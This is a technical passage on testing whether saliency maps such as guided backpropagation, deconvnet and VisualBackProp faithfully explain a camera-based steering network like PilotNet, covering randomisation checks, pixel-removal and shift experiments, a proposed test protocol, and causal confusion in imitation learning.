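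They then argued that the class has little effect on this copy. In the trained VGG-16, they compared two units in the first fully connected layer and found that their incoming weights had very similar distributions. They inferred that tracing back any unit in that layer gives nearly the same picture, F. The picture for a class is then a weighted sum of copies of F, and scaling removes the total weight:

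(h₁F + h₂F + … + h_M F) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M) = F

Changing the class changes only the weights h, so the picture stays the same. This step is less secure than the theorem about random networks, because two units can have the same distribution of weights and still apply them to different features. The argument therefore depends heavily on three experiments with VGG-16:

- **Two classes:** For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the team made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both the random and the trained network.
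- **An altered panda:** They changed a photograph of a panda slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same.
- **Partly random weights:** They kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and randomised the rest. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background as the number of trained convolutional layers grew. With all of those trained, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

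The panda is the weakest of these, since it is one image and the same pixels could reasonably drive both classifications. The partly random network provides the most useful evidence for explaining a decision, because it separates the features from the layers that use them. It also shows that Nie and colleagues went too far in calling these pictures unrelated in principle to the network's decisions, since the trained convolutional layers affect the picture and are part of how the network decides.

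Their gradient results conflict with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose gradient maps barely changed when they chose a different unit. The difference may come from how the two groups compared maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few pictures by eye, and a gradient map can keep the same blurred outline while its individual values change. A pixel-by-pixel distance would detect those changes.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the theory to other methods that remove negative terms during the backward pass, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They showed that the random weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as the filters are equally likely to point in any direction. They also tried deleting weights instead of randomising them. When they kept only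 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, or only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel, the maps lost much of their content. A map can therefore change little when a layer is randomised and still depend on that layer having many connections.

### Applying the theory to a steering network without pooling

All these results come from image classifiers, so any conclusion drawn from them about PilotNet is an inference. The theory agrees with the earlier algebra that a deconvnet without switches doesn't copy the image.

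Guided backpropagation should produce a partial copy of each frame, made up of the edges that activate the convolutional layers, regardless of how the head uses those edges.

The maps for right and left may also look similar. In the two-feature lane example, each starting signal picked out a different line because each feature had only one path to the output. In PilotNet, a value in the last feature maps can reach the output through 100 × 50 × 10 = 50,000 paths, with a mix of positive and negative weights. The passes from +1 and −1 will usually keep different sets of features, but those sets can overlap. Even if they don't, both can contain enough edge features to produce similar maps.

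The effect may be weaker in PilotNet than in VGG-16. PilotNet's first layer has only 24 filters with 75 weights each, compared with 256 filters of 147 weights in Nie and colleagues' small network, so a random PilotNet would give a rougher copy of the input image. The first layer of its head also has only 100 units, so differences between units would average out less.

### Randomising weights and labels

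*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into two general randomisation tests. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output down to the input. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, its map in each test should differ from the one for the original network.

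For the weight test, the team used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the label test, they trained the small networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared maps using four scores:

- the rank correlation of the pixel values, with their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
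- the structural similarity index
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map

As a reference, they compared gradient-based maps with random noise, which gave scores close to zero.

| Method | Result reported by Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Gradient | passed |
| Grad-CAM | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM) | failed |
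| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | depended on the score |

For the two methods in the last row, the result depends on which score is used. When the team randomised the top layers of Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost immediately, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values or something close to them, so the image can show through even when the gradient is random. Grad-CAM passed, but it scored about as high on structural similarity as guided backpropagation, so an engineer who used only that index might have failed Grad-CAM.

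In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but it still gave positive values to most of a digit's pixels. Someone who saw only that map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

The team also showed how a single random filter can produce an edge map. In a network that adds up one filter's ReLU outputs across the image, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

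An Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray resembles a steering network because both output a number. Guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps for the trained age network and for one with completely random weights.

However, that example may overstate the problem. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In the corrected results, randomising the last layers still didn't change the maps, but randomising the early ones as well did. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who found that randomising VGG-16's first layer alone blurred the picture.

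Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, credits them with showing that it fails. Sixt and colleagues did test it, using VGG-16 and 200 ImageNet photographs, and found that its maps were insensitive to the weights of the later layers. As with the earlier results, this finding doesn't transfer directly to PilotNet, because VGG-16 has pooling.

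Several versions of LRP failed too. One common version passes back only positive shares of the output. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting signal into the same pattern. This argument doesn't cover versions that also pass back negative shares, but with the usual settings they also converged on a single pattern in experiments. Sixt and colleagues found that the methods that converge produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class.

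This weakens one of NVIDIA's arguments for VisualBackProp. Bojarski and colleagues reported that its masks resembled those of LRP, which starts from the output. If they used a version of LRP that is insensitive to the last layers, the resemblance is little evidence that VisualBackProp can safely leave out the head.

### Does the outcome depend on the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a map can stay the same for a good reason when the network's weights are randomized. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so maps from a trained and a random network may both mark it. Their similarity is then weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show one object in the centre.

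They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image:

1. They removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether it was missing.
2. They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit images, and left others unchanged. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
3. They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of categories. It reached about 77% accuracy.

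Guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks in all three tasks. In the second and third tasks, both the guided backpropagation maps and the gradient maps highlighted the relevant object.

These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it depends on the head. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks whose convolutional layers also differed, and those layers could have removed the irrelevant object before the head received any features. Their results are therefore compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the fully connected layers of VGG-16 hardly affected the picture.

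Road scenes can pose the same problem as the digits. On an empty road with fresh paint, the lane markings are among the strongest edges, so even a random network might produce a map that follows them. Frames with shadows, tar seams or guard rails are a better test because they contain strong edges that a good controller should ignore.

Another criticism is that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so the largest ones continue to dominate the map. Zheng and colleagues attribute this argument to Binder and others, but dispute it. They found that tracing back only the smallest 10% of the nonzero activations in the higher layers of VGG-16 gave almost the same result as tracing back the largest 10%.

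Researchers still use the weight test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the standard measures and describes a newer version that averages the result over noisy copies of each image. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 to test its own method, but treated the result as a supplementary check because the test has known flaws. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as necessary but not sufficient.

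### Randomisation tests for steering

A steering version needs four changes to the network:

1. **Reverse the output:** flip the signs of the final unit's weights and constant.
2. **Randomise the head:** keep the trained convolutional layers and replace all the fully connected weights.
3. **Randomise the convolutions:** start with the fifth layer and continue down to the first, comparing maps after each step.
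4. **Shuffle the steering:** train a new network on the same frames with their 1/r values exchanged at random.

For PilotNet, the table entries "unchanged", "every sign flips" and "becomes the old map from −1" follow exactly from the algebra. The other entries are predictions based on the theory or on the classifier experiments.

| Method | Reversed output | Random head | All convolutions random |
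|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet from one activation | unchanged | unchanged | noise |
| Deconvnet from +1 at the output | becomes the old map from −1 | a different picture, still the same for every frame | noise |
| VisualBackProp | unchanged | unchanged | may still follow bright and dark areas |
| Gradient from the output | every sign flips | large change | noise |
| Guided backpropagation from +1 | becomes the old map from −1 | probably little change | probably a rough copy of the frame |

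The reversed output is mainly a check on the software, since any other result in that column would mean there is a programming error. It also shows why the choice of score matters, because a gradient map with every sign flipped has a signed correlation of −1 with the original but the same absolute values.

Randomising the head is the most informative test for explaining a steering decision because it changes how the network uses its features without changing the features themselves. Setting the head's weights to zero is also useful. The gradient and guided backpropagation would then give blank maps, even if randomising the head had hardly changed the guided backpropagation map. A blank map would show only that the method's calculation goes through the head, so it should not count as passing the test.

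The prediction for VisualBackProp comes from the same kind of average that Nie and colleagues calculated. If a layer has many random filters and no constant (bias) terms, its average response to an input patch z is proportional to the patch's magnitude, |z|. The averaged map of a random layer therefore roughly shows how active the layer beneath it was. Randomising only PilotNet's fifth layer would change the 18 values in the deepest averaged map but keep the detail from the other four layers.

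With all five layers random, the first average would increase with the magnitude of the normalised pixel values. If the normalisation sets mid-grey to zero, white paint on a grey road could still stand out in an untrained network. NVIDIA's masks changed during training, which is evidence that the trained filters matter, but a comparison with random filters would show how much of the final highlighting appears without training.

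The amount of data matters when training on shuffled steering. NVIDIA's 72 hours of video, sampled at ten frames per second, would give up to 2.6 million frames. PilotNet, with about 250,000 parameters, couldn't memorise that many random values and would probably learn to output their average whatever the image. Its gradients would then be close to zero, and scaling each map to full brightness would magnify whatever remained. An engineer could instead use a few thousand frames, confirm that the network has memorised the shuffled values, and train the comparison network on the same frames with the correct steering. The algebra doesn't predict how the maps will differ, because all the weights will have changed.

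The scores also need reference points. The engineer can measure how much the maps vary when nothing is wrong by comparing two networks trained correctly from different random starting weights, and can use maps of pure noise to find the score for complete disagreement. For VisualBackProp, the engineer should first correct for the bright band that PilotNet's layer sizes produce across the middle of every mask, because the band would make any two masks look similar.

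The deconvnet would pass a weight-randomization test, because its pictures of PilotNet should change greatly when the convolutions become random, even though those pictures reveal little about any particular frame.

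## Testing the highlighted pixels by changing the image

Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter to the steering requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the image. Randomising the network's weights only shows whether the map depends on those weights. The size of the changed region and what replaces it affect how informative the intervention is.

### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three photographs. At each position, they recorded the classifier's probability for the correct category and the total activity in the top-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also used the deconvnet to project that map back to pixels.

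The activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the deconvnet's picture. This supports the deconvnet's basic claim, that its picture shows what excited the feature map. The classifier's output did not always depend on the same pixels:

| Photograph | Strongest top-layer feature | Where covering hurt the classifier most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | the dog's face | the dog's face |
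| Car | lettering on the car | the wheel |
| Several objects, including a dog | faces | the dog |

When the square hid the Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the most likely label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus explained the third result by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the strongest one doesn't have to determine the category. Three illustrative photographs can't show how often the strongest feature and the decision depend on different pixels.

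Another experiment in the same paper shows why such tests need a control region. Zeiler and Fergus took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and compared how the network's features changed. A lower score means the changes were more alike across the five dogs.

| Covered part | Layer 5, the last convolutional layer | Layer 7, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
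| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 | 0.073 |

The comparison with random parts, in the last row, shows that only layer 5 clearly matches eyes with eyes. Without it, the two layers would look equally good. In layer 7, the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties, which are all above 0.01.

### NVIDIA's shift experiment

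Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested PilotNet's masks by moving pixels sideways instead of covering them:

1. Select the pixels where the mask is above a threshold.
2. Dilate the selection by 30 pixels, so that it also takes in everything within that distance.
3. Make three new images: one in which only this region moves, one in which only the rest moves, and one in which everything moves.
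4. Run PilotNet on each and record the change in 1/r.

They did this for a range of shifts to the left and right and plotted the median change over 200 images. Moving the highlighted region changed 1/r in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the rest of the image had a much smaller effect. This made the team confident that the method finds the regions most important for steering.

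Shifting pixels suits a steering network better than covering them. A shifted lane marking still looks like a lane marking, so the engineer doesn't have to choose what to put in its place. The engineer also knows how the steering should change. If the whole image moves to the right, the road appears further to the right, and the car should steer that way.

However, the strength of the conclusion depends on how much of the image the region covered, and Bojarski and colleagues did not report this. They wrote that they segmented the image presented to PilotNet, which suggests that they worked at 66×200 pixels. At that size, dilating a single pixel by 30 pixels in every direction gives a square of 61×61, or 3,721 of the image's 13,200 pixels. A few isolated bright pixels near the middle rows, spaced well apart, would be enough to fill most of the image:

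| Bright pixels | Share of the image after dilation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 85% |

These are upper limits, since a round dilation covers less than a square one and regions near the border lose part of their area. If the team dilated a larger camera frame instead, the shares would be much smaller. But 61×61 is also the receptive field of a unit in PilotNet's last feature map, and the team said it dilated the regions to allow for the larger receptive fields of higher layers. The team chose the exact amount by experiment.

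If the evidence for steering were spread evenly over the image and the network added it up, moving 85% of the image would produce about 85% of the full response, wherever the mask had placed the region. The layer sizes alone also make the middle rows of a PilotNet mask bright, so a threshold could select pixels there, and the dilation would then extend the region almost from top to bottom.

The team does not describe a control to test whether the mask identifies the pixels PilotNet steers by. They could have moved a random region of equal area, or the region around the strongest edges found by a standard edge detector. If moving the edge detector's region had changed the steering as much as moving the highlighted region, the experiment would have shown that PilotNet steers by edges, but not that the mask identifies which edges it uses.

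PilotNet's training makes it more important to choose the control region carefully. Bojarski and colleagues explained in 2020 that NVIDIA's software created images of a car off course by moving the ground and leaving everything above the horizon unchanged. The network was therefore trained on many examples in which the correct steering changed while the skyline stayed still, and this did little to make it steer by the skyline. Almost any region that covered most of the road might pass the shift test, and a random region of sky would be too weak a control.

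Cutting out a region and moving it also produces images unlike the training data. The moved region hides pixels on one side and leaves a gap on the other, and the network may treat the seam around it as an edge. The background test partly checks for this, because its images also have seams and gaps, yet the steering changed much less. But the region's outline moves when the region is shifted and stays in place when the background is shifted, so a network that steered by the seam would also have responded more strongly to shifting the region.

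This experiment is the best evidence in the PilotNet paper. It measures the steering output, which the mask never uses. It shows that, on a typical frame, anything more than 30 pixels from the bright parts of the mask has little influence on how PilotNet responds to a sideways shift. It does not show that the highlighted objects control the steering, because the moved region also includes their surroundings. A median over 200 images can also hide a sizeable minority of frames in which the mask missed the important pixels.

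### Removing highlighted regions one at a time

Kim and Canny built an intervention into their method for explaining a steering network. Their network divides the image into a grid of 200 positions and gives the features at each position a weight. The weights add up to 1 and form an attention map. Kim and Canny treated this map as a list of candidates, because attention has to include anything that might matter. For example, a network may need to give weight to foliage where road signs often stand, just to rule out a sign.

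To check the candidates, they scattered 500 points over the image, with more points where the attention was higher. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby points, and a convex outline around each group defined a region. They set the pixels inside one region to zero, ran the network again and measured how much worse its prediction became. They kept the regions that affected the prediction in the final map and removed the rest as spurious.

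Kim and Canny found that 62% of the blobs were spurious on driving video from the company Comma.ai, and 58% on video from a Hyundai-sponsored research centre at Berkeley. These figures are for attention maps, not deconvolution, but they suggest that a highlighted region can look plausible and still make no difference when an engineer removes it. Their filter would work equally well on a VisualBackProp mask. It would also address their criticism that deconvolution-style methods have no formal measure of how an extended feature, such as a whole lane marking, affects the output.

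The percentages depend on several choices:

- **Error or output:** Kim and Canny measured the loss of accuracy against the human driver. If a blob was misleading the network, removing it could change the steering a great deal and improve the prediction, and the filter would class the blob as spurious.
- **One blob at a time:** If either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, the filter could discard both.
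- **The size of the effect:** They do not give the loss of accuracy that a blob had to cause in order to count as causal. A stricter limit would produce more spurious blobs.
- **What they removed:** Their introduction describes setting the attention weights to zero, while their method section describes setting the pixels to zero. The first leaves the image intact, but the second puts a black shape on the road.

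### Measuring a whole ranking of pixels

Kim and Canny's filter gives a yes or no for each region. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, devised a way to score an entire map, and the deconvnet was one of the methods they compared. They divided each photograph into squares of 9×9 pixels and used the map to rank them. Starting with the highest-ranked square, they replaced its pixels with random values, ran the classifier, and went on to the next square. A good map should make the score for the predicted category fall quickly. Their measure is the average fall over all the steps:

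AOPC = average over images of [ (f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L)) ] / (L + 1)

Here x₀ is the original image, x₁ to x_L are the images after 1 to L replacements, and f is the classifier's score. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve.

The team replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times with new random values. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. As a control, they also replaced squares in random order, so every comparison was between images with the same amount of area replaced.

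Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored highest on all three collections. The deconvnet came second and clearly beat the random order. The gradient did worst. On one collection, where the classifier had been trained on a different set of photographs, it scored below the random order. The team included several of LRP's inventors, but it did not change the classifiers or tune LRP's settings.

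This is the strongest evidence that a deconvnet picture can identify pixels that matter to an output. It applies to classifiers with max pooling, and Samek and colleagues started the backward pass from the output, not from a strong activation. They also found that, in a network without pooling trained on handwritten digits, rotating a digit slightly changed the LRP map but not the deconvnet map. The deconvnet's second place therefore gives little support for using one on PilotNet.

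Bojarski and colleagues compared VisualBackProp with LRP because LRP had done best on this test. They used a version of LRP with a constant that keeps the calculation stable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel, a type that Samek and colleagues had found slightly better than the alternative. Running the perturbation test on both methods with the same road images would have shown whether the resemblance NVIDIA's team saw extended to the pixels that matter to the network's output.

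An engineer can't apply the formula to steering unchanged, because a classifier's score falls as evidence disappears, whereas a steering command can move either way. In the earlier lane example, the left line contributes +4 and the right line −4, and the car drives straight. Suppose that removing a line sets its contribution to zero:

| Order of removal | Output at the start | After one line | After both | AOPC |
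|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left line, then right line | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Right line, then left line | 0 | +4 | 0 | −1.33 |

The score averages to zero over frames of both kinds, wrongly suggesting that neither line matters. Using absolute changes would avoid that cancellation but lose the direction of each change. The last step would also still be zero, even though both lines have been removed by then. The engineer needs the signed change after each removal.

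### What should replace the removed pixels

Removing a lane marking from a digital image means replacing its pixels with others, and no replacement is neutral. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that black is a popular choice because values near zero seem neutral for a simple model. This argument fails if only part of the image turns black or if the network adds constants to its responses, as PilotNet does. On a road, a black patch may look like a shadow or a dark car, so a large change in steering might be a reaction to the patch rather than to the missing marking.

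Other fills also have faults. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compared simple fills, such as random colours or the average colour of the training images, with fills that use the surrounding pixels. The simple fills produced images that looked far from natural. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared eleven fills on one classifier by tracking how unusual an image became as each fill gradually replaced it, and found large differences between them. Some common fills also failed to remove information efficiently, which made the ranking of explanation methods unstable. An engineer's choice of fill could therefore change their conclusion about the deconvnet.

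Inpainting, in which a second network fills the removed area with a plausible replacement, gives more natural images. However, *Back to the Baseline* shows a case where two different masks led to nearly the same reconstruction and therefore the same score. Lane lines are especially prone to this problem. If an engineer removes a short stretch of a line, the inpainting network may redraw it. The steering would then stay the same, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the driving network ignored the marking.

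The shape of the removed area can also carry information. A road sign filled with grey is still recognisable from its outline, and a strip of grey along a lane marking still shows where the marking ran. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing pixels at random can disturb a classifier more than removing them in an orderly way, because the scattered pattern itself affects the prediction. A control region should therefore match the highlighted region in shape as well as area, so 600 scattered dots would not be a fair control for a thin, continuous line.

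One partial remedy is to give less weight to unnatural images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adjusts the result for each covered image by a score for how normal the image looks. For steering, this would reduce the influence of images unlike any in the driving data. But the score comes from a second model, which can be wrong about a rare but real scene, such as a road with no markings.

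For a lane marking on plain asphalt, the average colour of the surrounding road may be the best simple fill, since real roads have worn and missing markings. The same fill would turn a parked car into a blurred patch. Because no single fill suits every object, similar results from several fills are better evidence than a large effect from one.

### Regions that preserve a planned path

The 2026 study of multi-camera planners by Yang and colleagues uses interventions to build the map in the first place. It divides the six camera images into small patches of similar colour and searches for the patches that best explain the planned path. A set of patches S scores

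F(S) = −a × (distance from the original path when only S remains) + b × (distance when S is gone)

where a and b are weights. The first term rewards regions that are sufficient for the plan, and the second rewards regions that are necessary. The search adds whichever patch raises F most, given those already chosen, and each patch's importance is the increase it brings.

This handles the two lane lines that Kim and Canny's filter could miss. Suppose the path stays the same if either line remains, the path moves 3 metres if both are gone, and a and b are 1.

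| Patches chosen | Path error with only these | Path change without these | F | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | −3 | |
| Left line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both lines | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both lines get an importance of 3 instead of zero.

Testing every patch at every step would take too long, so the team first ranked groups of neighbouring patches and then ranked the patches within each group. On 1,000 samples from the nuScenes driving dataset, this averaged 174 seconds per sample for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. A full search took about four to five times as long. VisualBackProp needed 2 milliseconds per mask, although on a far smaller network and different hardware. The planner maps are therefore suitable for studying recorded drives but not for monitoring a moving car, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

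They scored their maps by adding or removing the top-ranked patches and measuring the effect on the path. The maps did much better than those from RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results, but slightly worse than those from the full search. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity the test measures, using the same patches and fill. A different fill would have made the test more independent.

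The team then tested whether they could use the maps to predict when the planned path would run into another object. They expected a planner that relies on very little of the scene to be at greater risk, so they based their predictions on three statistics from each map: how concentrated it was overall, how concentrated it was within each camera's view, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

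| Information used to predict collisions | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three statistics from the maps | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| The same statistics from RISE maps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Number and layout of objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Ten other measures of the scene | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Map statistics and the ten measures | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

The maps contain information about risk that the layout of the scene does not. The result also held when the team fitted the prediction on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest. But ten simple measures, such as the car's speed and the number of nearby objects, came fairly close to matching the maps on two of the planners.

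The link with the size of the path error was weaker. For each planner, the three statistics together had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with error size, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. For UniAD, the car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.4. The statistics were more useful for picking out the worst cases. When the team flagged the 10% of new samples with the highest predicted error, they caught 40% to 42% of the samples whose actual error was in the top 10%.

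None of this shows that a map identifies the right pixels on a given frame, because a map could be inaccurate in detail and still become more concentrated when the planner performs poorly. The images were recorded, so a "collision" means that the planned path overlapped an object's position in the data. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a safety certificate.

### Using a map to find failures

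A map can also be useful for making a controller fail. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, did this with a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. They searched for a few circular patches of noise that would disturb the steering across many different images while altering as few pixels as possible. One version of the search was more likely to place patches where an attribution map from Integrated Gradients was bright.

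The median success rate was 70.0% with the map and 57.5% without it. The two versions otherwise used the same search over several images, so the difference is good evidence that the map directed the noise to influential places. NVIDIA's shift experiment lacked this kind of control.

However, this result concerns regions that matter in general. Sohail and colleagues summed the absolute values of the maps over a set of representative images, which removed the direction of each pixel's influence and most of what was specific to any one frame. The combined map might mainly show where the road usually appears. Comparing it with a fixed patch over the lower middle of the image would show how much the gradients added.

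They also tested some of the patches on the real robot. When the simulator predicted a failure, the robot failed 95% of the time, but the simulator predicted only 67% of the robot's failures. Tests that alter simulated images can therefore miss weaknesses that appear with a real camera.

Many researchers still show maps without testing them. *TuringPAI* (2026) presents a driving model for use on a vehicle's own computer and includes Integrated Gradients maps for two versions of it in two left turns. One version's map is brighter around a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left, which the paper suggests may indicate an additional cue for the planned path. Removing that person from the image and comparing the two versions' paths would test this directly.

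### A protocol for a steering network

An engineer who wants to test a PilotNet mask, or any other map, could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the area in advance.** Take the brightest 5% of the map, which is 660 of PilotNet's 13,200 pixels. If the region needs dilating, report its area afterwards.
2. **Choose controls of the same area.** Use the strongest 5% of edges from an edge detector, the brightest 5% of the average map from other frames, and ten copies of the highlighted shape placed at random on the road. Dilate them in the same way. Keep all of them out of the bottom five rows and the rightmost three columns, which PilotNet's last feature map never uses.
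3. **Use several fills.** Try the average colour of the surroundings, a blurred copy of the image, texture from a nearby piece of road, and inpainting. Look at the inpainted images to make sure that the object has not reappeared.
4. **Remove each region, then keep only that region.** Also remove likely substitutes together, such as both lane lines.
5. **Shift the region as well.** Compare the effect with the effect of shifting the whole image, and shift the control regions by the same distance.
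6. **Record the signed change in 1/r for every frame.** Report the spread as well as the median, and keep left and right separate.

The network is small enough that these tests need little computation. With 200 frames, 13 regions, four fills, and both removal and keeping, steps 1 to 4 take 20,800 forward passes, not counting the joint removals. Each pass needs about 27 million multiplications in the convolutional layers, for a total of roughly 560 billion, which an ordinary graphics chip can do in seconds.

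Invented results show how to read such a test. Suppose the engineer removes the part of each region on the left side of the road, and then the part on the right:

| Region | Change in 1/r, left part removed | Change in 1/r, right part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest 5% of the mask | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| Strongest 5% of edges | −0.009 | +0.009 |
| Same shape elsewhere on the road | −0.001 | +0.001 |

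On a straight road, a change of 0.010 would put the car into a turn with a radius of 100 metres. The highlighted pixels clearly affect the steering more than other parts of the road do, and the two sides push it in opposite directions. But the mask does hardly better than the edge detector, so the test gives little reason to think it found what the network learned. If the change were −0.010 with a black fill and only −0.001 with road texture, the engineer should suspect that the network was mostly reacting to the black shape.

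## What a reconstruction can say about a controller that learned by imitation

A map of a steering network passes every test described so far if removing the highlighted pixels changes the steering, removing control regions hardly changes it, and the map changes when the network's head changes. An engineer can use such a map to identify which pixels produced the command in that frame, but even a perfectly accurate map can't show whether a car should steer by those pixels. This matters for behaviour cloning because training rewards a network for predicting the driver's command, and many things in a road image predict that command without being a reason for it.

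### Two cues that agree in the recordings

On a motorway, a driver follows the lane, and the vehicle ahead usually does too. In an invented example, a network computes

s = w × lane + (1 − w) × vehicle

Here "lane" is the value of 1/r that would keep the car in its lane, "vehicle" is the value that would follow the vehicle ahead, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network learns. While the vehicle ahead stays in the lane, the two values are equal. Every w then gives the correct command, so the training error can't favour one over another. The values differ when the vehicle ahead takes an exit to the right and the lane goes straight on:

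| Weight w | Output when both follow a gentle curve | Output when the vehicle ahead exits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

A network with w = 0.5 would match the driver perfectly on the gentle curve. An accurate map of it would highlight the lane lines and the vehicle ahead, much as NVIDIA's published PilotNet masks did, and most people would approve of it. Painting out the vehicle would change the steering, which would confirm the map. But at the exit the car would begin a turn with a radius of 200 metres and leave its lane. To find this fault, the engineer needs frames in which the two cues call for different steering.

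### Causal confusion

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied imitation-trained controllers that fail because they rely on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. They illustrate the problem with a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The driver brakes for a pedestrian, but braking lasts for many frames, and the light is on in nearly all of them. A network can therefore reproduce most of the recorded braking by braking whenever the light is on. It would fail on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered would have to use the pedestrian.

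The problem arises because past actions affect what the camera sees next. Let Xₜ be the image at time t and Aₜ the expert's action. The previous image and action, Xₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁, influence the whole of Xₜ. Some parts of Xₜ, such as the pedestrian, cause Aₜ, while others, such as the light, are only correlated with it through Xₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁. The correlation holds in the recordings, including those kept back for validation, but it can break when the network drives because its own actions replace the expert's.

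De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One received the usual input, and the other also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on validation data, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's actions better than the other network but scored lower when it played.

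They found a similar pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks of the same design received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's past path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on validation data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
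| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information made better predictions but drove worse. Causal confusion would produce this result, but the experiment didn't test whether the network was copying its previous actions. The Pong result is better evidence about the mechanism because the researchers knew which misleading cue they had added.

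*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal description. It argues that the underlying problem is covariate shift (another name for distribution shift), which grows because the network's actions affect its later inputs. It proposes measuring and correcting for that shift instead of searching for causes. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy than for interpreting a map, because on either account a network can rely on something that predicts the driver's action well in the recordings but badly once the network is driving.

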